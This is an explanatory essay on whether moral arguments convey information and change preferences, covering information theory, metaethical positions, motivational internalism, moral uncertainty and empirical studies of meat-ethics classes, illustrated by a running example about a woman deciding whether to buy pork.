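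If this reasoning proves that moral facts are never information beyond the ordinary facts, it also proves that nobody learned anything when Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, after it had gone unproved for three centuries, since that theorem is also true in every possible world. Logicians call this problem the scandal of deduction. The measure also assigns infinite information to a contradiction, which is false in every world. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this and called a contradiction "too informative to be true". They said that logical truths might still carry information in a psychological sense, and that the amount could differ from person to person. Their model works well for facts that could have been otherwise, such as the width of a stall, but it cannot settle whether moral facts are information, because it gives the same answer for all necessary truths.

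Chalmers (2011), in *The Nature of Epistemic Space*, starts instead from what might be true for all a person knows. An ancient astronomer saw one bright object in the evening sky and another in the morning sky without knowing that both were Venus. On the usual understanding, there is no possible world in which Venus is not Venus, yet for all the astronomer knew, there were two objects. Chalmers uses the term "scenario" for a fully specific way things might be, and on his account we learn by ruling out scenarios.

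Chalmers's main version of this account still leaves no room for learning mathematics, because it excludes any scenario that a person could refute by reasoning alone, however long that took. Mark Jago objected to this in *Logical information and epistemic space* and proposed allowing every scenario that is not obviously impossible, although what counts as obvious is sometimes vague. Chalmers also sketches looser versions. One of them allows whatever a person could not rule out by non-moral reasoning. He calls the results "moral scenarios", and they can differ in which moral claims go with which ordinary facts. He acknowledges that nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to build such spaces of scenarios. The model becomes trivial if anything can be a scenario, but requiring scenarios to be consistent implies that the people it describes know all of logic.

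For a simple case like Ana's, we can build the space by hand. Suppose she is unsure whether her pork comes from stalls or a farmyard, and about the principle that it is wrong to cause serious suffering for a small pleasure. Suppose also that farmyard pigs do not suffer seriously and that nothing else could make buying pork wrong. She then has four scenarios, and the table shows which remain open if she accepts each of the three messages.

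| Scenario | Report on the stalls | The principle | "Buying pork is wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls, principle true | open | open | open |
| Stalls, principle false | open | excluded | excluded |
| Farmyard, principle true | excluded | open | excluded |
| Farmyard, principle false | excluded | excluded | excluded |

If the four scenarios are equally likely, the report and the principle carry one bit each. The friend's bare verdict explains nothing, but it carries two bits because it is true in only one scenario. So moral messages can reduce Ana's uncertainty in the same way as ordinary ones. But the table assumes that the principle is either true or false, and philosophers disagree about whether it is and about what would make it true.

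### Natural facts under another description

Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. Naturalists are realists who think these are natural facts, the kind science studies. *Realism Moral* (2014) lists several natural properties that philosophers have identified with being valuable, including being pleasant and being the object of a preference that would survive full information. Railton identifies the right act with what would be rational if everyone's objective interests counted equally.

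Suppose he is right and the interests of sows count. Then someone who knows what the stalls do to sows, what pork does for people, and how all their interests compare already knows the facts that make buying pork wrong. Full non-normative information includes the moral fact under another description, much as the information that a glass holds H₂O includes the fact that it holds water. A moral argument could still teach Ana that the two descriptions fit the same act.

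This comparison is also the naturalist's answer to G. E. Moore. In 1903 Moore argued that goodness cannot be a natural property because, however we describe a thing in natural terms, a competent speaker can still wonder whether it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* gives the modern reply. Competent speakers could also wonder whether water was H₂O, and it took empirical research, rather than knowledge of what the words mean, to show that it was.

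Railton thinks we have reason to accept moral facts because they help explain what happens. He imagines a society that everyone believes to be just, although it gives too little weight to the interests of some of its members. Those members may become alienated and demoralised before anyone's opinion about justice changes. The injustice itself, rather than a belief in it, then helps explain the unrest, which can lead people to see the injustice. His historical examples include movements for the vote and for collective bargaining. He allows that a group may be too weak or scattered to protest effectively. Sows cannot organise at all, so people have less chance of learning in this way that they are treating sows wrongly.

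A thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons challenges the comparison with water. They imagined a planet whose people use "wrong" as we do, to blame one another and to guide their conduct, but apply it according to a different natural property. If "wrong" worked like "water", these people would be talking about something other than wrongness, so if they said that buying pork was not wrong and we said that it was, we would not be disagreeing. Most readers think we would be. If they are right, the meaning of "wrong" is not fixed by whichever natural property a community's use of the word follows.

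Railton also accepts that moral facts may leave a rational person unmoved. He discusses David Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever he benefits from it. The knave can tell just people from unjust ones, and uses that knowledge to plan his frauds. He can admit that his own attitude is unjust and add, "But what is that to me?" On this account, Ana could have complete moral information and use it only to predict when her friend will be angry with her.

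### Facts beyond the natural ones

Non-naturalists such as Derek Parfit and David Enoch think there are moral facts over and above the natural ones, so a complete natural description of the world would leave them out. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, defends this view with the case of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. Michael Smith calls the exception arbitrary. But the man could remove it by not caring about future agony on any day, and Chappell thinks this would compound his error. The man would then know how the agony would feel and have no conflicting attitudes, but according to non-naturalists he would still be missing the fact that agony is worth avoiding.

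Non-naturalism offers the clearest sense in which a moral argument could inform someone who knows everything else. It also makes it hardest to explain how anyone acquires the information. Railton remarks that causal contact with moral facts would be "intolerably odd" if they were unlike any natural fact. Sharon Street argues that natural selection shaped what people value, for example by favouring parents who cared for their children. If this process had no connection to independent moral facts, our values would match those facts only by a remarkable coincidence. The non-naturalist could say that our ancestors survived because they grasped moral truths, but biologists can explain the survival of caring parents without mentioning moral truth.

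Enoch replies that survival is usually a good thing. Creatures that evolved to value what helps them survive will therefore value some things that really are good, and reflection can take them further. This reply defends our beliefs about what is good by relying on one of them. That may be unavoidable, since we also have to trust some of our senses to check the others, but the reply will not persuade anyone who doubts that there are independent moral facts.

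Enoch argues for that separately in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), where he compares normative facts to electrons. We are justified in believing in electrons because physicists need them to explain the world, and Enoch thinks we likewise need normative facts to deliberate. When Ana wonders what to cook, she treats the question as having an answer she could get wrong, not as a matter of waiting to find out what she will want. Critics reply that needing to assume something does not show that it is true. Physicists' explanations would probably fail if there were no electrons, so their success is evidence that electrons exist, but Ana could deliberate just as well even if she were wrong to think her question had an answer.

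### What follows from a standpoint

Constructivists avoid the problem of access by holding that moral truths are whatever follows from an agent's standpoint or from a specified procedure. On this view, we discover moral truths by working out what someone is committed to, which is more like proving a theorem than detecting a distant planet. Constructivists mainly disagree about whose standpoint matters.

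Christine Korsgaard starts from commitments she thinks every agent has. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. When they endorse the desire, they treat their own choice as making its object worth pursuing, and so they value themselves as beings who can choose ends. Korsgaard argues that they cannot consistently value this capacity in themselves and disregard it in others. *Fellow Creatures* (2018) extends the argument to animals. On this view, when Ana treats her own comfort as worth pursuing, she supposes that what is good for her matters because she is a creature for whom things can be good or bad. A sow is such a creature too.

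If Korsgaard is right, a moral argument shows Ana what she is already committed to, even if she has never cared about an animal. The difficult step is from one's own good to the good of others. Ana might say that her comfort matters *to her* and the sow's comfort matters *to the sow*, and she seems able to choose and act while holding that view. Enoch adds that even if agency did involve these commitments, a person could ask why she should be an agent in Korsgaard's sense rather than something very similar that lacks them.

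Street gives up the claim that all agents share these commitments. On her account, a consideration is a reason for Ana if the judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of Ana's other judgements about reasons. Moral information is then partly information about Ana, and an argument that shows her a truth about her reasons might give a neighbour with different values a false belief about his own.

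This makes it relatively easy to say what moral information is and how people get it, but it also means that a person with terrible values may have no moral information to gain. Street discusses a perfectly coherent Caligula, who values torturing people for fun and has no other values that conflict with doing so. She accepts that he has no reason to stop, though the rest of us have every reason to lock him up. Many philosophers reject the theory because of this. Street thinks such a person would be so unlike any real human being that our intuitions about him are a poor guide.

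### Worlds and norms

Expressivists hold that moral statements primarily express attitudes or plans rather than describe facts. This seems to leave moral statements with no information to convey, and some early expressivists, such as Charles Stevenson, treated much moral argument as persuasion. Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) gives a more precise account, which represents a person's state of mind with pairs, each consisting of a possible world and a complete set of norms that forbid, permit or require actions. Making a moral judgement rules out some of these pairs. For example, someone who judges an act permissible rules out every pair in which the act is a lie and the norms forbid lying. Gibbard later replaced the norms with plans for what to do in every possible situation, but kept much the same structure.

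To put Ana's table in Gibbard's terms, we replace "principle true" with a set of norms that forbids causing serious suffering for a small pleasure, and "principle false" with a set that permits it. Ana removes the pairs with the farmyard world when she reads the report, and the pairs with the permissive norms when she accepts the argument. Her friend's verdict can let her remove either group of pairs, depending on what she already accepts. If she has settled on the strict norms and trusts her friend, she learns how the farmer keeps the pigs when she hears that buying pork is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case, in which a person known to be a utilitarian calls an act right and so conveys that it maximises utility.

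Gibbard devised the pairs partly to explain how moral sentences work in arguments. Someone can say "if lying is wrong, then getting your brother to lie is wrong" without condemning anything, so the sentence cannot simply express disapproval of lying. In Gibbard's system, the sentence rules out the pairs whose norms forbid lying but permit getting your brother to lie. Sinnott-Armstrong (1993) objects in *Some problems for Gibbard's norm-expressivism* that Gibbard's solutions to such problems in effect give up expressivism.

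One of the worlds is the actual one, and Ana is better informed if she keeps it and removes the others, but none of the sets of norms is actual in that sense. When she removes the permissive norms, she has changed her mind, but we can't tell from the pairs whether she has learned something or merely hardened an attitude.

Simon Blackburn tries to answer this with quasi-realism. He begins with attitudes and tries to show that we can still legitimately speak of moral truth, fact and knowledge. On his view, to say that it is true that cruelty is wrong is just to say that cruelty is wrong, and so to condemn it. An expressivist who condemns buying pork can therefore say that Ana has learned a moral truth. The expressivist can also make sense of the thought that she herself might be mistaken, as a worry that she would give up her opinion if she became better informed, more imaginative or more coherent.

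Egan argues in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* that this account of error fails for a person's most basic moral views. Suppose Ana holds a view that would survive every improvement. If being mistaken means that some improvement would lead her to abandon the view, she cannot be mistaken. Other people can be mistaken even about views that would survive every improvement by their own lights, because Ana may reject those views. So each of us could say that other people may be fundamentally wrong about morality but that we cannot be. Blackburn rejected the charge, and expressivists still disagree about how to answer it. If Egan is right and Ana's values were already stable in this way, she could not coherently wonder whether she lacked further moral information.

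### If every moral claim is false

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie agreed with realists that moral statements are meant to describe facts, but argued that there are no such facts. He thought that people who call an act wrong mean that there is a demand not to do it that holds whatever anyone wants, and he found nothing in the world that could make such a demand. He also thought that differences in ways of life explain the variety of moral codes better than the idea that some societies perceive moral facts poorly. His view is called error theory because it implies that ordinary moral judgements are mistaken.

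Bar-Hillel and Carnap counted false statements as information. Floridi disagrees in *How to Account for Information* and says that false information is not information. If Floridi and Mackie are both right, Ana's friend misinforms her by writing that eating pork is wrong. Ana still gets information from the report on the stalls and from the part of the moral argument about what buying pork causes.

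If error theory is true, moral argument might not improve Ana's preferences. Suppose she gives up pork only because the argument convinces her that eating it is wrong. Her new preference then depends on a false belief, as the petrol drinker's did, and a fully informed Ana would go back to eating pork. An assistant that served her informed preferences would need to tell her that nothing is morally wrong. But it could not honestly add that she was entitled to eat pork, since Mackie's arguments count equally against entitlements.

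A false statement can be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on information describes a caterer preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. A false forecast of 201 guests helps the caterer more than a true forecast of between 100 and 200. The false forecast helps because it is close to the truth, but on Mackie's view there is no moral truth for Ana's beliefs to be close to. If moral beliefs are useful, it must be for some other reason, such as helping people cooperate, as Mackie thought they did.

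Most people find it easier to believe that Mackie made a mistake somewhere than that torturing a child for fun is not wrong. Opponents also point out that if, as he argues, no demand can hold regardless of what anyone wants, there may be no demand to follow the evidence either, and then nobody is at fault for ignoring the evidence for error theory. Some error theorists accept this. Others distinguish standards of evidence, which they think describe how beliefs come to be accurate, from moral standards.

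### What is moral information worth?

Ana does not have to settle any of this to ask how much trouble a moral question deserves. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call something moral information if possessing it should change a person's confidence in at least one fundamental moral claim. Arguments, experiences and intuitions can all qualify. They chose this definition to avoid taking sides on what moral facts are, and they value such information as decision theorists value a weather forecast:

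*value of information = expected score of the best choice after learning − expected score of the best choice now*

Suppose Ana is choosing between pork (option A) and a vegetarian meal (option B) for a family party. Her credence, or degree of confidence, is 0.7 in theory 1, on which animals matter little, and 0.3 in theory 2, on which they matter a great deal. The scores represent how strong the reasons for each option are.

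| | Theory 1 (0.7) | Theory 2 (0.3) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pork | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| B: vegetarian | 4 | 20 | 8.8 |

If Ana has to choose now, she should serve the vegetarian meal, which has an expected score of 8.8, even though she thinks theory 2 is probably false. If she could first learn which theory was true, she would serve pork under theory 1 and the vegetarian meal under theory 2. Her expected score would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13, so the information is worth 13 − 8.8 = 4.2. All of this value comes from the chance of learning that theory 1 is true, since she would switch to pork only in that case.

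The calculation assumes that the two theories' scores are comparable, so that a difference of one point means the same on both. MacAskill and colleagues show how much can depend on this. Suppose that on ordinary morality a unit of animal welfare has one ten-thousandth of the weight of a unit of human welfare. A view that weighs them equally could raise animals to the level of humans, which makes eating meat a grave matter, or lower humans to the level of animals, which leaves it as minor as before. In Ana's case, dividing theory 2's scores by ten leaves its ranking of the meals unchanged, but her expected scores become 7 for pork and 3.4 for the vegetarian meal. She should now serve pork, and the information is worth only 0.6. If nothing settles how the theories' scores compare, the information has no definite value.

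In 2009, Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson raised a further problem for expressivists. Ana might be nearly certain that an act is slightly wrong, or only half convinced that it is very wrong. If her moral judgement is just an attitude of disapproval, the strength of that attitude cannot represent both how sure she is and how wrong she thinks the act is.

Moral arguments are also less reliable than a perfect forecast. Suppose Ana can consult the philosophical literature, and it supports the true theory 90% of the time. The information is then worth about 3.2. If the literature is right less than about 59% of the time, it is worth nothing, because she should serve the vegetarian meal whatever she reads. MacAskill and colleagues work through a larger case, in which a foundation has $10 million to spend on malaria nets or on campaigns to get hens out of cages. Its leader has only 1% credence that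 cage-free conditions matter morally, but if they do, the campaigns would do far more good than the nets. She should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million to know for certain whether they do. If philosophical argument is 90% reliable, she should pay up to about $2.3 million for it; at 75%, about $300,000; and at 70%, nothing.

These figures depend on people doing what they judge to be best. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of an ice-cream seller who is too lazy to rent a stall even when he knows the sun will shine, so the forecast is worthless to him. If Ana would serve the same meal whichever theory she came to believe, learning which one is true would be worth nothing to her for this decision.

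## Does accepting a moral conclusion change what a person wants?

Suppose Ana reads the argument about pork, finds no fault in it, and concludes that buying pork is wrong. She may now want pork less, but philosophers disagree about whether she could still want it just as much. If she could, she might learn a moral fact and ignore it, as she might ignore the price of a car she doesn't want. Otherwise, accepting a moral conclusion always changes what a person wants to some degree.

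### The moral problem

Smith's *The Moral Problem* starts from three claims that are each plausible but hard to combine. As Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates them, they are roughly these:

1. A person who judges that an act is right expresses a belief about an objective matter of fact.
2. A person who judges that an act is right is, other things being equal, motivated to do it.
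3. A person is motivated to act only if they have a suitable desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and beliefs and desires are separate states.

The third claim comes from Hume. Ana can believe there is gin in the cupboard without wanting any, and no belief about what is in it will make her go to the cupboard unless she wants something. But if her judgement about pork is also just a belief, it is hard to see how it could bring a motive with it, as the second claim requires.

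Philosophers have resolved the conflict among these three claims by rejecting one of them. A. J. Ayer rejected the claim that moral judgements express beliefs. He thought they express feelings, so on his view Ana has not really accepted the conclusion until her attitude to pork has changed. Philippa Foot rejected the claim that accepting a moral judgement is enough to motivate someone, so she could allow that Ana accepts the conclusion and still needs some further desire before she acts on it. John McDowell rejected the claim that motivation always requires a separate desire. He thought someone who sees a situation properly can be moved by what she sees.

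Smith accepts all three. He thinks a moral judgement is a belief about what everyone would want if they were fully rational. Suppose Ana believes that a fully rational Ana would want her to avoid pork, but she has no desire to avoid it. Smith says this combination is incoherent, so it will not last if she is rational. The desire is still separate from the belief, and she may fail to acquire it if she is not fully rational.

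This requirement only rules out holding the belief without the desire, so Ana could also comply by dropping the belief. It also applies whether or not the belief is true. Smith has conceded that his argument for agreement among rational people failed. If they would not agree, beliefs of this kind are false, but a rational person who held one would still acquire the matching desire. So a change in Ana's desires does not show that she has learned anything. Alexander Miller and Seth Whittington proposed restricting the second claim to people who *know* that an act is right, which would tie motivation more closely to information. Smith objects that their version no longer explains why philosophers such as Ayer denied that moral judgements are beliefs. Those philosophers were impressed by how moral conviction, which can be mistaken, motivates people.

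### The person who agrees and doesn't care

Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it, at least in a rational person. It differs from Williams's reasons internalism, which is about which reasons people have. The strong version allows no exceptions, but it requires only some motivation, so it is consistent with a smoker lighting another cigarette while thinking he ought to quit. Conditional versions are more limited. Smith's applies only to people who are practically rational, and others apply only to people who are psychologically normal. Motivational externalists say that the connection is never necessary, and that most people are moved by their moral judgements because they happen to care about morality.

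Externalists usually argue from the example of the amoralist, a person who judges that an act is wrong and does not care. In a 1999 paper that Wallace (2001) calls a powerful case against internalism, Sigrún Svavarsdóttir described a cynic named Patrick, who could help a persecuted stranger with almost no sacrifice. When a friend tells him he is morally obligated to help, Patrick readily agrees but says he can't be bothered, and he never shows regret. An internalist has to say either that Patrick doesn't mean it or that something is wrong with him. Svavarsdóttir thought we should keep open the simpler explanation, that he believes what he says and is indifferent to it.

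R. M. Hare had already suggested in 1952 that an internalist could treat amoralists as using "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. A visitor to a strict religious community may say that whistling on the Sabbath is wrong, meaning only that the locals condemn it. Smith defended the related thought that the amoralist lacks something needed to make a moral judgement. He compared the amoralist to a man blind from birth who wears a device that lets him feel colours through his skin. The man calls tomatoes red as reliably as anyone, yet many people would hesitate to say that he has fully grasped what "red" means.

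The inverted-commas reply does not fit every amoralist. David Brink, who defended externalism in 1989, insisted that we can imagine someone who regards certain demands as genuinely moral, not just conventional, and remains unmoved. Suppose everyone Ana knows thinks that buying pork is fine. She reads the philosophers, decides that her neighbours are mistaken, and keeps buying it without a qualm. When she calls buying pork wrong, she can't be reporting her neighbours' view, because they think it is fine. This example doesn't refute the comparison with colour, but that comparison assumes that motivation is to moral judgement as sight is to colour, which an externalist denies.

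Depression poses a different difficulty, since depressed people were once moved by the same judgements that no longer motivate them. Michael Stocker pointed out in 1979 that tiredness, illness or despair can drain a person's motivation to pursue what they still believe to be good. Alfred Mele described a woman whose husband and children have died in a plane crash. She has helped her sick uncle for years and still believes that she ought to, but in her depression she has no motivation to do it. It would be strange to say that she now uses "ought" in inverted commas. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2012) reports that philosophers now regularly assume that cases like these make the strong version too strong. Smith's version allows for them if her depression makes her less than fully rational.

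It is less certain that depression really works this way. In *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, Strandberg and Björklund mention Michael Cholbi's argument from clinical evidence that depression typically leaves moral motivation in place. They answer that this does not matter if internalism is a claim about the meaning of moral words, because the woman's case then need only be conceivable.

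### Evidence from brain damage

Adina Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, argued that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, are "walking counterexamples" to any internalism with real content. These patients keep their intelligence and answer moral questions much as other people do, but they often do not act on their answers. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *moral judgment and motivation* includes Phineas Gage, the railway foreman who survived an iron rod passing through his head in 1848, among such patients.

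Cholbi replied that the patients may not believe the moral statements they make. Someone can reason that if slavery is wrong, then so is selling slaves, without holding any opinion about slavery. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answered that such reasoning alone would not let the patients say whether selling human beings is wrong. They would also need a view on whether slavery is wrong, and they answer as everyone else does.

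Cholbi also argued that the patients are bad at judging what other people believe, and so are unreliable about their own beliefs. He assumed that people can justifiably attribute a belief to themselves only if they could justifiably attribute it to others. Roskies pointed out that Fermat knew he believed his last theorem when he had no grounds for thinking that anyone else did. She thinks the damaged area is needed to acquire moral concepts but not to keep them, and that the injury disconnects moral thought from emotion and action. Similarly, patients with damage to the hippocampus have trouble forming new memories but still remember their earlier lives, and nobody doubts that they believe what they remember.

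It is harder to show that the patients have no moral motivation at all. Leary (2017), in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, argues that they form weaker judgements than other people when deciding what to do, so they are moved less and their desire for larger and quicker rewards wins. Strong internalism is compatible with a very faint motive, and a record of bad choices cannot rule one out. The patients also make poor decisions in many other parts of their lives, so Smith could say that their practical rationality is damaged. Roskies had already argued that internalism weakened enough to escape the evidence is no longer interesting. This objection is fair against anyone who counts a person as irrational simply for being unmoved, but less fair against Smith, who gives a separate account of what is incoherent in such a person.

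### What non-philosophers say about the amoralist

In one survey of 102 specialists in metaethics, 45 accepted or leaned towards internalism and 37 accepted or leaned towards externalism. Philosophers on both sides appeal to what we would naturally say about people like Patrick, but their theories may shape their intuitions. Several researchers have therefore asked other people about such cases.

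Shaun Nichols told 26 undergraduates about a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care, and 85% of them agreed that the man really understands that it is wrong. When Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues repeated the study word for word with 93 people recruited online (*Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, 2014), only 48% agreed.

Björnsson and colleagues then wrote more careful stories. In most of them, a shopper chooses between two identical phones at the same price and learns that if she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children in Sudan. She thinks that not taking it is the sort of act she classifies as "morally wrong", but she has not the slightest impulse to take it and tells the cashier that she doesn't care which phone she gets. Because she would lose nothing by taking the left phone, respondents cannot suppose that self-interest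 outweighed a weak moral motive. The researchers varied the explanation for her indifference, and in one version she instead feels torn because she prefers the other phone's colour. They asked some respondents whether the shopper understands that her choice is wrong, and others whether she believes it.

| The shopper | Said she understands | Said she believes |
|---|---|---|
| feels torn, but gives in to another desire | 85% | 80% |
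| is listless after a personal crisis | 81% | 70% |
| lacks empathy and compassion | 76% | 46% |
| is unmoved, for no stated reason | 55% | 36% |
| calls "wrong" only what others call wrong | 51% | 45% |

Respondents were readiest to credit the shopper with a moral belief when they could see what had blocked its usual effect, roughly as a conditional internalist would expect. Björnsson and colleagues conclude that a majority of people probably have an internalist idea of moral belief. They discount some of the contrary answers because respondents credited the shopper without empathy with a belief about as often as the shopper who merely follows other people's usage. But when other respondents were asked whether the shopper *herself* thinks her choice is wrong, 49% said yes for the shopper without empathy and only 20% for the one who follows others. Many people therefore seem to distinguish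 an amoralist from someone who uses "wrong" only to mean what others call wrong, and to think that the amoralist has a moral opinion of her own.

Strandberg and Björklund obtained nearly the opposite result. They gave six stories to 176 people in Sweden, almost all of them students. In the simplest, a woman watches a television programme about a famine and is "not motivated at all, not to any extent" to give money. When asked whether she could think she is morally required to give, 76% said yes. The figure was 79% when the story added that she was mentally healthy, and the same when it added that she was deeply depressed. It fell to 60% when she was apathetic and 42% when she was a psychopath. A conditional internalist should expect more people to say yes for the apathetic woman than for the healthy one, but fewer did. In a follow-up study, 81% thought a whole society could regard some acts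 as morally required without any of its members ever being moved to do them.

Björnsson and colleagues object that the person in these stories might still be slightly motivated, but that seems unlikely because the stories explicitly rule it out. The wording of the questions may be a better explanation. Strandberg and Björklund asked whether an unmoved person *could* have a moral opinion, while Björnsson and colleagues asked whether this one *does*. Someone can answer yes to the first and no to the second, because indifference is good evidence that a person doesn't mean what she says, even if it isn't proof. Internalism is a claim about what is possible, so Strandberg and Björklund's question tests it more directly. Neither study shows that everyone has the same concept, and Smith conceded in 2024 that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he had assumed.

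### Wanting to do what is right, whatever it is

Externalists hold that moral judgements don't motivate people by themselves, so they need to explain why good people so reliably act on them. In Smith's example, a friend persuades a lifelong libertarian voter that he ought to vote for the social democrats. If the voter is good and strong-willed, he becomes motivated to vote for them. An externalist can say that he wanted to do the right thing all along.

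Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, uses an example about boats to distinguish two senses of wanting to do what is right. "I want a sloop" may mean that I want some sloop or other, or that I want a particular sloop in the harbour. Philosophers call the first reading *de dicto* and the second *de re*. Similarly, a person may want to do whatever is right, under that description, or she may care directly about the things that make acts right, such as the sows' suffering, without thinking of them as a matter of right and wrong.

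Smith argued that the voter's *de re* concerns can't explain his change of heart, because before the conversation they favoured the libertarians. A *de dicto* desire can explain it, since he wanted to vote rightly and now has a new opinion about how. But Smith thought this explanation made the good person a fetishist about morality. He imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger, and who wants to save his wife only because he believes it is right. His wife might reasonably have hoped he would want to save her because he loved her. Smith's own explanation is that in a rational person the new judgement produces a new desire directly, without relying on a general desire to be moral.

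Lillehammer's replies are persuasive. He describes a woman who has grown tired of her husband and meets a charming stranger at a party. For the moment she is indifferent to her husband's feelings, and only her standing wish to do what is right keeps her from an affair. He also describes a father who knows that his son is a murderer and that going to the police will send his son to the gas chamber. If the father goes because it is right, nobody should think better of him for wanting his son's death for its own sake. Lillehammer adds that externalists can accept direct concerns too, since experience, education or reflection on a moral belief can lead someone to care about strangers for their own sake. Externalists deny only that a person who doesn't come to care in this way must be irrational.

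Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, distinguishes four readings of the fetishism charge and finds that none succeeds. Aboodi (2017), in *One Thought Too Few*, argues that some situations require the *de dicto* desire, in particular when a person is unsure about her own deepest values and needs to inquire into them. Ana was in that position when she weighed two theories about animals before a family party. A wish to get the answer right could guide how much effort she put into finding out whether the sows matter, which her direct concern for them could not do.

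Wanting to do whatever is morally right makes people easier to mislead. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly imagines two women who have always acted well, Diana de Dicto and Deirdre de Rey. A very clever teacher convinces both that morality requires something they had rightly refused to do. Diana starts doing it, but Deirdre says "screw morality" and still refuses. Arpaly compares Deirdre with Huckleberry Finn, who believes that he ought to hand over his friend Jim, an escaped slave, but finds that he can't. On one reading of the novel, Huck is moved by Jim's humanity, which is what makes helping him right. Huck would have benefited from a sound moral argument, but he also benefited from failing to act on an unsound one.

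### How Ana's preference changes

The fetishism debate is about which motives are admirable. Even if Smith is right, Ana may have the *de dicto* desire, and how she responds to a moral conclusion depends on the motives she actually has.

| Ana | When she accepts that buying pork is wrong | Is this a better-informed preference? |
|---|---|---|
| wants to avoid doing wrong, whatever it is | she wants to avoid pork as a means to that | yes, if the conclusion is true, even on the narrowest view |
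| cares directly about animals | nothing need change, unless the argument also shows her something about the sows | yes, if she learned a fact about the sows |
| is rational in Smith's sense | she comes to want to avoid pork for its own sake | only if moral facts count as information, or the change counts as good reasoning |
| is an amoralist | nothing changes | it is the same preference as before |

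The first row is a problem for anyone who would exclude all moral facts. If Ana wants to avoid doing wrong and buying pork is wrong, she needs to know that it is wrong for the same reason the drinker needed to know about the petrol. Learning this need not change her intrinsic desires. Brandt's ban on evaluative language would exclude the fact she needs to satisfy one of them. He could defend the exclusion by denying that there is any such fact, but he would then be relying on a view about morality rather than a rule about information.

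Arpaly remarks that the good people we know have both kinds of concern, along with many others, so the same conclusion may inform one of Ana's desires and leave another untouched. Her meal-planning assistant could not tell from her agreement with the argument which desires she has. If she only enjoys ethics as a puzzle, she might accept every step and still keep bacon on her shopping list. But if she has said that she never wants to do wrong, even unknowingly, the assistant has reason to mention the argument, just as it would mention an allergen to someone who wants to stay well.

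## Do moral arguments change what people actually do?

Ana might agree that buying pork is wrong and still keep bacon on her shopping list. To find out how common this is, researchers have given people moral arguments, some written by AI systems, and recorded what they bought or how much money they gave away.

Arguments like the one Ana received contain facts about farms as well as a moral principle. To find out whether the principle does anything, we would give one group the report on the sows' stalls, and give another group the same report followed by the principle:

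*effect of the moral part = change after facts and principle − change after the same facts alone*

Almost nobody has made this comparison. Most experimenters compare people who read facts and principle together with people who read about something else.

### Classes on the ethics of eating meat

For a long time, hardly anyone had measured conduct. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) found two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of gifts to student charities. They suggested that ethics classes had no overall effect, but four studies were too few to settle the question.

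In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer followed 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article in which James Rachels argues that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for fifty minutes and could watch a short film with footage from farms. The rest read and discussed an article by Singer on giving to charity. Cokelet and Singer expected the students who read Rachels to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

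The researchers obtained 13,642 dining-card purchases by 495 of the students. They focused on purchases of $4.99 or more, to leave out small snacks. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat-ethics group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Afterwards, 43% of the meat-ethics group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Many students seem to have cut back a little, since the receipts show only one clear case of a student becoming a vegetarian.

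A second measure showed no effect. The researchers gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and in each group 10% of those who used them bought something vegetarian. But only a third of the students used their vouchers, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

This design cannot separate the effect of the moral argument from the effect of the facts. Rachels both describes how farmers treat animals and argues about it, and many students watched some of the film. Also, all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and some told their students so.

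*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) dealt with two of these complications. All 730 students read Rachels, but only about half saw the film, and most of the teaching assistants ate meat. The researchers had receipts for 113 of these students and for 226 others not taking the classes. The table gives the share of purchases that contained meat, before and after the discussion.

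| Group | All purchases | Purchases of $4.99 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Article, discussion and film | 30% → 21% | 51% → 37% |
| Article and discussion only | 30% → 25% | 50% → 47% |
| Not in the classes | 31% → 30% | 52% → 53% |

The film made no detectable difference to what students said. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 35% to 51% among students who saw the film and from 37% to 56% among those who did not. When teaching assistants invited students to pledge anonymously to avoid such meat for 24 hours, 36% of those who had seen the film pledged, compared with 41% of those who had not.

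The purchases are harder to interpret. Without the film, the fall in meat buying was only just statistically significant across all purchases, and could easily be chance among larger ones. After allowing for differences between individual students, the researchers estimated that the odds of buying meat fell by about a third with the film and about a quarter without it, but both estimates are so uncertain that the true effects could be equal. So the film was probably not necessary, though it may have helped. A vegetarian teacher was not necessary either, since students with meat-eating teaching assistants cut back about as much. But the students who skipped the film still read Rachels's facts together with his principle, so comparing the two groups does not separate the effect of the facts from that of the principle.

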